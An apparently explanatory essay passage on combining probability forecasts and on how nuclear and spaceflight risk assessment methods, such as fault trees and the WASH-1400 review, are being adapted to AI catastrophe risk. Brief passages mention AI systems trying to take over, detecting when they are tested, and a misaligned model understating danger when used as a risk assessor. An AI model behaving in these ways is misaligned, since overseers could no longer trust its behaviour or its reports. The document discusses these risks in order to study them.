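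Pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving consistent results whether people forecast an event or its opposite. The geometric mean of probabilities would combine forecasts of 99% and 1% into about 10% for the event, and also about 10% for the event not happening. Supporters of the geometric mean of odds also cite two large comparisons of pooling methods in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, although in one of them the geometric mean of probabilities did better still.

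It also gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after the experts update on a shared discovery. If both experts agree that the discovery multiplies the odds of the claim by five, the pooled forecast is 14% either way. With arithmetic means, pooling first gives 23% and pooling last gives 20%. This is a weaker objection to the arithmetic mean than it seems. Someone who thinks one of the two experts is right should trust the second expert more after the discovery, because it was less surprising on that expert's view. Adjusting the weights accordingly raises the 20% to 23%.

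The main argument against the geometric mean of odds is that one very confident sceptic can cancel a serious warning. Suppose one surveyor says a holiday flat has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 0.00003%, but it would still be sensible to sleep elsewhere. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness. If one forecaster in ten is certain of catastrophe, the average can't fall below 10%, however good the other nine's reasons are.

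Carlsmith's reviewers illustrate both problems. Eleven of them gave a definite total, if Soares's is 77%.

| Pooling rule | All eleven | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.3% | 20.1% | 6.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4% | 7.4% | 0.9% |

Leaving out Thorstad's estimate triples the geometric mean of odds but hardly changes the arithmetic mean. Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates account for about 70% of the arithmetic mean, so leaving both out cuts it by nearly two-thirds. The median is less sensitive to how high or low the extreme estimates are, but that also means it would be the same if Soares had said 10%.

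One reasonable guideline is to use the geometric mean of odds for forecasters who have weighed the same range of considerations, and the arithmetic mean for models that can't all be true. The AI dispute has elements of both. The reviewers read the same report and knew many of the same arguments, but Thorstad's total depends on rejecting the case for power-seeking, while Soares's depends on accepting something like it. This conflict makes the arithmetic mean more appropriate for a bet, though a reader who finds Thorstad's argument much more convincing should give his total more weight.

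Some forecasting researchers also push the pooled figure further from 50%, a step called extremising. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate clue that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of four to one. Together the clues justify odds of sixteen to one, or about 94%. Extremising a low pooled estimate of AI catastrophe would lower it further. The argument for doing so is weak here because people who have all read Carlsmith's report don't have separate clues to combine.

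### When the whole distribution matters

Two people can accept the same bets and still have reason to act differently. Suppose one is certain that the risk of catastrophe is 18%, while the other thinks it is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. A safety programme would halve the risk and cost 6 units, on a scale where the catastrophe is a loss of 100 units.

| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 3% | Expected loss if the risk is 33% | Average |
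|---|---|---|---|
| Never run the programme | 3 | 33 | 18 |
| Always run it | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Run it only if the risk is 33% | 3 | 22.5 | 12.75 |

Both people should run the programme if they have to decide now. But the second should be willing to pay up to 2.25 units, the difference between the last two averages, for research that would reveal the true risk first. Economists call this difference the value of information. The first person would gain nothing from the research. Its value depends on whether the result could change the decision. If the programme cost only 1 unit, it would be worth running at either level of risk, so the research would be worthless.

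Bates draws a similar lesson from the synthetic chains. In a low-risk world, governments might handle AI roughly as they handle natural pandemics, responding heavily only when one breaks out. In a high-risk world, they might give up much of AGI's economic benefit to prevent a catastrophe. Bates therefore recommends spending more to find out which kind of world we are in, a recommendation that doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, and estimates that finding out could save trillions of dollars.

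The argument depends on treating the spread of the chains as uncertainty that research could resolve. One respondent might think survival will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040, while another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would write 50%. The second could learn a great deal from research today and the first could learn nothing, but a questionnaire that accepts only single numbers can't distinguish them. Some respondents complained that they couldn't enter a range. The spread of the chains measures how much people disagree, and the amount that research could reveal might be much larger or smaller.

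The distribution can also mislead a funder about what is worth trying, because different disagreements can produce the same spread of numbers. Suppose three-quarters of forecasters think alignment will fail and a quarter think it will succeed. If they disagree about the mathematics of AI, more work may do little whichever group is right. But if they disagree about whether small developers without safety teams will be able to build AGI, a law or an agreement between companies could change the answer.

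Even the conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world depends on what the six stages describe. If the respondents had given the same answers about six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same procedure would put the chance of survival below 3% in about half the worlds, and we would probably live in a very dangerous one. The results skew towards whichever outcome needs fewer things to happen, so sampling the inputs can't correct a mistake in the model's structure.

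The more useful part of Bates's analysis compares the chains below 3% with those above 35%. The two groups differed most in their answers on deliberate misuse and disempowerment, and Bates suggested studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. The superforecasters also differed most from Carlsmith on disempowerment. Tests of whether operators can detect and stop misbehaving systems could provide some evidence, but success with today's systems would not show how well the same measures would work against more capable ones.

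## What risk assessment in nuclear power and spaceflight found

For half a century, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying uncertain probabilities for the stages leading to it, such as component failures and human errors. They can compare some of these estimates with what happened afterwards.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what might happen next, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. An AND gate in a fault tree means that everything below it has to fail to cause the failure above, and an OR gate means that any one failure is enough.

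Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years on average. It has two backup generators that share a fuel tank, and each has a 4% chance of failing to start. The fuel has a 0.04% chance of being contaminated, which would stop both generators. The fault tree for "no backup power" has an OR gate at the top, which connects contaminated fuel with an AND gate for the two generator failures. If the generators fail independently, both fail 0.16% of the time (4% × 4%). Adding the 0.04% for the fuel gives a 0.2% chance of having no backup power.

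That 0.2% becomes the probability of one branch of the event tree. Suppose when the backup fails, there is a 20% chance that nobody restores power before the reactor's core overheats.

| What happens after the power cut | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | 0.1 × 99.8% | 0.0998 |
| Backup fails, but staff restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.2% × 80% | 0.00016 |
| Backup fails and the core overheats | 0.1 × 0.2% × 20% | 0.00004 |

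Power cuts would damage this plant's core about once in 25,000 years. In a full assessment, analysts repeat the calculation for burst pipes, stuck valves and every other starting point they can think of, then add up the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage. Carlsmith's six premises correspond to a single branch of one such tree.

The tree also helps engineers decide what to fix. Halving each generator's failure rate would cut the risk of damage by 60%, while perfectly clean fuel would cut it by only 20%. This comparison can hold even when the total is wrong. If power cuts happen every year, the plant is ten times as dangerous as the tree implies, but the generators are still its bigger weakness. But if the chance of fuel contamination is 0.4% instead of 0.04%, the fuel is the main problem, and engineers who relied on the tree would have worked on the generators first by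 mistake.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 a US government study estimated how much harm a large reactor accident could do, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate that likelihood (Nuclear News, 2021). He proposed combining fault trees with more powerful computers and the growing records of how plants had operated. The NRC's resulting *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It allowed for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

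After a long controversy over these figures, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method. They disagreed that event trees and fault trees are fundamentally flawed, because the trees only apply logic.

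Lewis and colleagues also accepted subjective probabilities, without which WASH-1400 could have reached no numerical conclusion. Their example was horse racing, where the final odds are the opinions of experienced people and match the results remarkably well over time. In WASH-1400, engineers gave such probabilities only for individual steps, not for the meltdown as a whole, and many of these steps were types of event they knew well. But Lewis and colleagues worried about steps for which there was no experience, such as the bursting of the reactor's pressure vessel, and wanted extra caution about any result that depended heavily on one. In an AI estimate, there is no experience of any stage from high-impact failures onwards.

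The reviewers criticised the study's handling of shared causes of failure much more harshly. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion demands. If one failure in every hundred also disabled the other two rods, all three would fail once in a million. The study treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion.

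Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the true value lay at the geometric mean of the two bounds. Their arithmetic mean is one in two million, 500 times the geometric mean. The dispute over averages in Bates's survey also arose from the difference between these two kinds of mean.

Evidence from real plants was available soon afterwards. During a test at a German reactor of American design, staff found that the rapid shutdown system didn't work. This was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time. This is four to five times the failure probability in WASH-1400. A single observed failure can't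 establish a precise rate, but it rules out the more extreme guesses.

### The error band

The reviewers' best-known conclusion was that an uncertainty factor of 5 was too small. They could not say what the right factor was or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The study had probably underestimated shared causes, which would make the true risk higher. It had also given operators no credit for improvising, as they did during the Browns Ferry fire, which would make the true risk lower. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had misjudged the risk in either direction but was sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

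Several practices had narrowed the uncertainty band. The team sometimes derived a probability distribution from a few data points. It left some uncertainties out of the final calculation, including the one about the control rods. It also studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred, without widening the band to allow for differences between them. Those differences could be large. One of the two reactors had an automatic pump cut-off that reduced the calculated chance of a meltdown after one kind of failed shutdown by a factor of ten, but many other reactors had no such device.

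A band that is too narrow can also make the central figure misleading. WASH-1400 reported medians, which some readers took for means. Lewis and colleagues treated this as a failure of clarity rather than of statistics, but their finding that the band was too narrow makes it more serious. WASH-1400 generally assumed log-normal distributions, in which the true value is as likely to be more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. If a factor of 5 each way covers 90% of the possibilities, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If covering them takes a factor of 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median. An analyst who gets the median right but understates the spread will therefore understate the mean, which is the probability to use in a bet.

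The nuclear industry disputed parts of the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. Although it defended the study, it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. A paper in Nuclear Technology, *WASH-1400* (1981), cites an industry report that conceded only that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". The two sides disagreed about whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but neither argued strongly for the original error bounds of a factor of 5.

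### What the trees left out

Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to list every route to an accident, and thought an analyst could at most give reasonable grounds for believing that the missing routes add little risk. They defined a significant omission as one that would at least double the total risk, and noted that nobody had found one in the three years since the study appeared. Some of them still had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would be found. Others reasoned that if large omissions existed, warning signs should have started to appear in several hundred reactor-years of operation, and that the missing routes would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that any analysis of such a complex machine could show with high confidence that the risk was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

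They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study said. The suspected error resembles one found in an experiment with a shortened fault tree for a car that won't start, in which even mechanics gave too low a probability to "all other problems".

WASH-1400 did much better at finding weak points. It found that a check valve problem contributed most to the meltdown risk in one of the two reactor types, and the plants concerned had dealt with it by 1978. It also found that small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances such as a pump stopping) were important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation reflected these findings. Six months later, a transient at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a small leak through a valve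 that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The Lewis review found the error band too narrow but could not determine how wide it should have been. One way to find out is to have several teams assess the same installation separately. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised four such exercises in the 1980s, on systems reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the modelling of event sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). In the common-cause failure exercise, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability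 exercise (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

In the systems reliability exercise, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A team's stated uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to how much its estimate would differ from that of another equally qualified team. Carlsmith's range, from 0.1% to 40%, is unusually wide for one person's estimate, but four of his twelve reviewers still gave overall probabilities outside it.

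A later European project, ASSURANCE, examined the causes more closely. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from government agencies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed an ammonia storage plant. All seven received the same documents and could visit the site together and question the staff. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. After seeing how much their estimates differed, they agreed on facts such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries a year, and calculated again.

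| What breaks | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After agreeing on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe from the ship terminal to the refrigerated tank | 20,000 | 6 |
| Distribution pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Main feed pipeline | 42 | 26 |
| Arm for unloading ships | 1,400 | 615 |
| Arm for unloading trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe from the ship terminal came from how the teams had defined the problem, not from their judgements of risk. One team had analysed 10 metres of pipe and others up to 900. Some had allowed for the pipe being in use only a few hours a year, while others assumed that it was always full. Once the teams shared these facts, their estimates were within a factor of six of each other. Other differences persisted because the teams used different databases of failure rates, or chose different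 figures from the same database.

One team divided failure of the arm for unloading trucks into four possible causes: the arm itself breaks, the truck moves, a flange (the collar joining two pipes) is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three. Those guesses dominated its total, which was 14,000 times as high as the lowest estimate. Without that team, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest. The team was not necessarily wrong. Trucks do sometimes drive off while still connected, and the teams with low estimates may have left this out because no database listed it.

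Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread in estimates as one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck arm. Their table shows a second clear exception, the truck's tank, where agreeing on the facts widened the spread. One team had rated this accident the least likely of the eleven, then raised its estimate about 600-fold in the second round, making it that team's fourth most likely.

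The project's most encouraging finding was that the teams largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. Before the recalculation, four of the six teams ranked the ship-unloading arm first, and all six reportedly ranked the truck's tank last. Rankings do seem more reliable than the absolute figures because, as the generator example suggests, an error that affects every branch alike leaves their order unchanged. But an error in one branch can still move that branch from last place to near the top.

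The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require instead of estimating frequencies. It concluded that the truck's tank was among the most likely to fail and the ship-unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Its method ignored how strong each barrier was, and four weak barriers can be easier to get past than one strong one. The number of stages is therefore a poor guide to risk in a chemical plant, as it was in the dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy.

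The teams also disagreed about what the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed that the tank vanished and all 15,000 tonnes of ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Garfinkel had the same difficulty interpreting a trillion dollars of damage, and unlike the teams, he had no drawings to consult.

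The disagreements would have mattered to a town planner who needed to know how far from the plant a burst pressurised tank could kill people. One team estimated 570 metres and another 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams disagreed about whether 8% or 60% of the ammonia would evaporate.

Agreement between teams would not have shown that their estimates were correct. In *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008) compare the problem to marking essays, where two examiners may give the same grade without either having judged the essay well. They were preparing a study that would compare predictions of human error with what reactor crews did in a simulator in Norway. No similar test exists for Carlsmith's disempowerment stage, so forecasters can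 compare their answers only with one another's.

### The Shuttle's first flights

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported this range in an appendix to its findings. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

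Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The probability of a first loss on exactly that flight is about 0.8% under the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, and about 0.001% under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The accident was therefore nearly 800 times more likely under the engineers' estimate.

The Shuttle's first 25 flights were much less informative about whether the engineers were right. About 25 years later, NASA analysts used what they had since learned about the vehicle's faults to estimate the risk on the early flights at around 1 in 10. At that risk, the probability of a first loss on the 25th flight is about 0.8%, the same as under the engineers' estimate. Twenty-four successes and one disaster were thus enough to discredit the lowest estimate, but not to distinguish between two others that differed tenfold. Over the whole programme, NASA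 lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the retrospective figures are right, the risk fell greatly over that time, since they put it at about 1 in 90 on the last flights.

### Which reactors to count

Reactor accidents are rarer, so the operating record provides less evidence about their rate. When Lewis's group reported, power reactors of the type used in the United States had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown. At the rate in WASH-1400, the expected number of meltdowns in 500 reactor-years is 0.025, and at ten times that rate it is 0.25. At either rate, the most likely result was no meltdowns.

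American nuclear plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years and had one severe core accident, at Three Mile Island. At the predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of such accidents is 0.2 and the chance of at least one is 18%. The record is therefore somewhat worse than predicted, but one accident is far from enough to refute the prediction.

The worldwide record looks worse. By the end of 2011, reactors had accumulated roughly 15,000 reactor-years, over which the WASH-1400 rate implies 0.75 meltdowns. There had been three accidents, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986, and at Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but they count as one accident in this calculation because one tsunami disabled all of them. At the WASH-1400 rate, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

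Analysts disagree about whether these accidents should be counted together. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment building, and WASH-1400 did not claim to cover it. Operators also changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so accidents in older plants may be weak evidence about newer ones. Others reply that every accident prompts repairs, so an analyst who excludes accidents whose causes have been fixed will have none left to count until another happens for a different reason. Pooling all the reactors probably overstates the risk at the best modern plants, but counting only plants without known faults assumes that their undiscovered faults are harmless.

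Lewis and colleagues had faced a version of this problem in 1978. Besides the commercial record, there were some 2,000 reactor-years of experience on naval vessels, which they thought might not apply to power stations. They were more willing to use outside data on the failure of individual parts. They judged that data on similar valves and pipes from other industries, despite their faults, were better than relying on the few failures in nuclear plants alone. They also wanted analysts to routinely add new failures and operating experience to the models.

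### What engineers have that AI forecasters lack

Engineers can count how often a reactor's parts fail, such as how often its valves stick, without waiting for a meltdown, and then use the tree to combine these failure rates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this approach doesn't work for present AI systems. Developers build these systems by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, rather than by assembling separately designed parts with known functions, and they have no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. There is little historical data on whole systems, and the systems have no parts comparable to valves whose failures could be counted instead. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance the ways a system might fail, whereas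 general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where nobody can make a comparable list.

Engineers also learn from near misses. The fault in the German shutdown system harmed nobody because staff found it in a test. Analysts could still estimate a failure rate from it because they knew how often plants tested the system and how often they needed it. AI developers can record cases in which a system misbehaves. To estimate a probability of disempowerment from these cases, they would have to know how many further safeguards each case would have had to get past and how often those safeguards fail. Nobody has such counts for most of the later stages.

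Operators can build up experience with a design that stays the same for decades. Even then, one pump cut-off could make part of the risk differ tenfold between reactors of the same general type. AI developers replace their systems far more often, and each new system may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Forecasters may therefore learn very little about the APS systems in Carlsmith's argument from a failure rate measured on this year's systems.

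Finally, a valve that sticks once in a thousand trials will stick about as often in service, if the conditions are similar, because valves don't respond to being tested. WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its totals, partly because a saboteur's choices have no comparable failure rate. Someone who wants to cause an accident can look for a route that the analysts overlooked. An AI system that sought power might do the same. Carlsmith suggested in his reply to Garfinkel that such a system might be able to tell when it was being tested, in which case a thousand trials without a failure would not show how it would behave afterwards.

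## Engineering methods applied to AI risk since 2025

Since 2025, several groups have tried to adapt PRA to AI despite these difficulties. Most of their numerical work concerns cybercrime rather than a loss of human control, because for cybercrime they can start from records of past attacks.

### Hazard lists and probability bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. An analyst can't list such a system's failures part by part, so the assessment starts from the system's "aspects". These include what it can do, what specialised knowledge it has, which tools it can use and which areas of society it could affect.

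Assessors then trace how harm might develop, both forwards from an ability of the system and backwards from a harm to the abilities it would require. The purpose is to stop them from considering only the hazards that everyone already talks about. The drawback, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is a potentially overwhelming number of scenarios. They also summarise the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

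P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

This is a three-stage estimate like Carlsmith's. Tests provide evidence mainly about the first stage, and even there, failing to demonstrate a capability doesn't prove that the system lacks it. Assessors have to rely on their own judgment for most of the rest.

Assessors choose a likelihood band rather than a single probability, and the bands together span many orders of magnitude. A matrix then combines likelihood with severity into one of ten risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues reasonably consider precise probabilities unjustified for events with no history, but multiplying bands makes the imprecision grow quickly. If an assessor puts each of the three probabilities between 1% and 10%, the product lies anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. Choosing one tenfold band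 for the total therefore requires a further judgement. Assessors must write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, so critics can see their reasoning.

### From test scores to expected losses

In December 2025, Murray's team at SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, published a method that covers fewer scenarios in more detail and gives each part of a scenario a number with a range.

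| Step | What people measure | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | How common different attacks have been | Which combinations of attacker, target and method to model |
| Divide each scenario | – | The stages and the links between them |
| Estimate the risk without AI | Recorded attacks and losses | How to fill gaps in the records |
| Choose indicators of AI ability | Scores on standard tests | Which test is relevant to which stage |
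| Estimate the effect of AI | – | What each score implies for each stage |
| Combine the estimates | – | The shape of the distributions and which links to ignore |

The method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the success probability is itself a product of the probabilities for each stage. If 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the expected loss would rise about fivefold, to $51 million, whereas a 20% increase in each would only about double it.

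The starting figures, which describe attackers who get no useful help from AI, come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, whose records omit many attacks that failed or that nobody noticed. To test whether an expert reviewer would catch errors, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

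The next step is to connect those figures to what an AI system can do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, each with 40 computer security problems. They asked experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and then to estimate a stage's probability of success for attackers who had that system. Interpreting a measured benchmark score in terms of a real attack therefore requires judgement. Some stages also need skills, such as deceiving people, that are quite unlike those the benchmarks tested.

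The experts followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They first answered alone. Superforecasters then led a discussion of the experts' answers and reasons, and the experts answered again. The researchers combined the second set of answers. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Letting experts state their own confidence is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

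SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this exercise, and nine took part. They covered one scenario, which required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%.

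An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The researchers measured whether experts did this with a correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group's average and 0 if there were no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. For some experts, as in the European reliability exercise, a narrow range did not indicate that colleagues agreed. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

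### Combining the experts' answers

SaferAI's calculation avoids two problems that affected Bates's survey. Its simulations take all the values in a chain from the same expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together. It also converts each best guess into a mean. For a quantity, the formula is:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

The computer fits a distribution to the expert's range, using the lowest and highest values as its limits. If the best guess is 20 attackers and the limits are 10 and 120, the distribution's mean is 35.

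The method treats links between stages more roughly. Experts estimate each stage's chance of success assuming that the previous stage succeeded, not that all the earlier ones did. This makes no difference if a stage can succeed only after every earlier stage has. Otherwise it can miss much of the effect of a shared cause. In the two-worlds example, where six stages each have a 90% chance in worse worlds and 30% in better ones, the shortcut gives 60% × 0.75⁵, or 14%, when the right answer is 26.6%. Murray and colleagues point out that the benchmark score captures some of the link between stages, since a more capable AI system helps at several of them. The score wouldn't capture the effect of a victim's security being poor throughout. For simplicity, the team also set the allowance for unlisted routes to zero.

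The human experts had taken weeks to assess one scenario, and there were nine to cover. For the full set, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that the human experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower, even if the probabilities of success were identical. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased the risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's.

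In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two they reduced it, partly because the language model gave ranges that were too narrow. In the example with 20 attackers, if the model had raised the best guess to 22 but given limits of 15 and 30, the mean would have fallen from 35 to 22. AI would then have appeared to reduce the number of attackers even though the best guess had risen. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them, as Carlsmith published his, so that experts could find exactly where they disagree.

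### Setting a limit with a Bayesian network

Several AI developers have published capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards or restrict a model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that most of these thresholds are all-or-nothing and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Magic, which develops AI for programming, is more specific, and one of its criteria is a tenfold reduction in what certain attacks would cost an expert.

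One proposal is a Bayesian network in which test results, attackers' behaviour and defences all influence a final risk level, such as "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable". The network might put the probability of "intolerable" at 4%, for example, and a regulator could set a limit on that probability. The modeller can change one input at a time to see which ability or defence affects the result most. Tests and incident records supply some of the inputs, but people have to choose which events to include, decide which events influence others, and estimate many of the conditional probabilities by judgement.

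An expert's opinion can enter the network as if it were test data, with the number of attempts it counts as depending on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert estimates a 20% success rate, and this counts as ten attempts. If a test then finds 20 successes in 40 attempts, the combined estimate is 22 out of 50, or 44%. If the same opinion counted as 100 attempts, the estimate would be 40 out of 140, or 29%. Overconfident experts would therefore be the hardest to correct with new evidence, and SaferAI's results suggest that confidence is a poor basis for weighting opinions.

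Jackson and colleagues suggest several checks on a finished network. Its structure should match known attack patterns, specialists should find it reasonable, it should cover the whole subject, and its results should agree with other measures of risk. It should also predict new incidents from earlier data, the only check that compares it with actual events.

They illustrate the approach with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal money or information, but they don't propose a definitive threshold. Even a perfect network wouldn't settle how much risk is intolerable, which they call a societal question. They note that the people exposed to the risk usually have little control over it. Aviation regulators made such a choice when they required that failures preventing a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. The regulators, however, had a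 clear event to count and many flights to compare it with.

### What the workshop left open

In their 2026 paper on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with the network proposal and list problems that neither has solved. The most basic is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against later floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the events that would test it.

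Researchers can partly test a multistage model by giving one group of people an AI system, having another group attempt the same task without it, and comparing the difference with the model's estimate for the corresponding stage. They can also vary the inputs to see whether the same factors remain the most important. If they do, the model is less vulnerable to bad inputs, but its stages could still be wrong.

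The participants were also unsure how finely to divide a scenario. A narrow stage is easier to match with a benchmark and may show where a safeguard would help most, but many doubted that the available data justified more detail. Murray and colleagues add that experts judging narrow stages may each picture a different way of carrying them out, so the combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind. An expert who judges a broader stage can allow for methods that nobody listed, but leaves more of the reasoning unstated.

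People who can make these judgements are hard to find because they need to understand both the field in question and how AI is changing it. The participants considered using superforecasters but didn't know whether forecasting skill would carry over to questions as technical as how one AI capability affects one stage of an attack.

There was more disagreement about using language models as experts. Models are cheap and always available, and SaferAI found their answers largely coherent, but nobody has shown that the answers are accurate. The simulated experts also differed from one another less than the human experts did, which could reflect real agreement or the same opinion repeated five times. The method may also be circular, because the models providing the estimates resemble the systems being assessed. A misaligned model that could recognise that it was being used to assess risk might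 have an incentive to understate the danger. Officials may also trust a model's judgement less than a person's, even if the model is better at forecasting.

The participants expected to need several risk models. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual losses but rank the same safeguard as more helpful, and that shared ranking could be more useful than an accurate total. The teams that assessed the ammonia plant also agreed more about rankings than about frequencies. However, AI risk models that relied on the same few experts and benchmarks could all be wrong in the same way.

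### Asking for the probability of catastrophe directly

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study that did not estimate risk in stages. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

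For each area they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. Assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average for this level was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five areas remained above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more.

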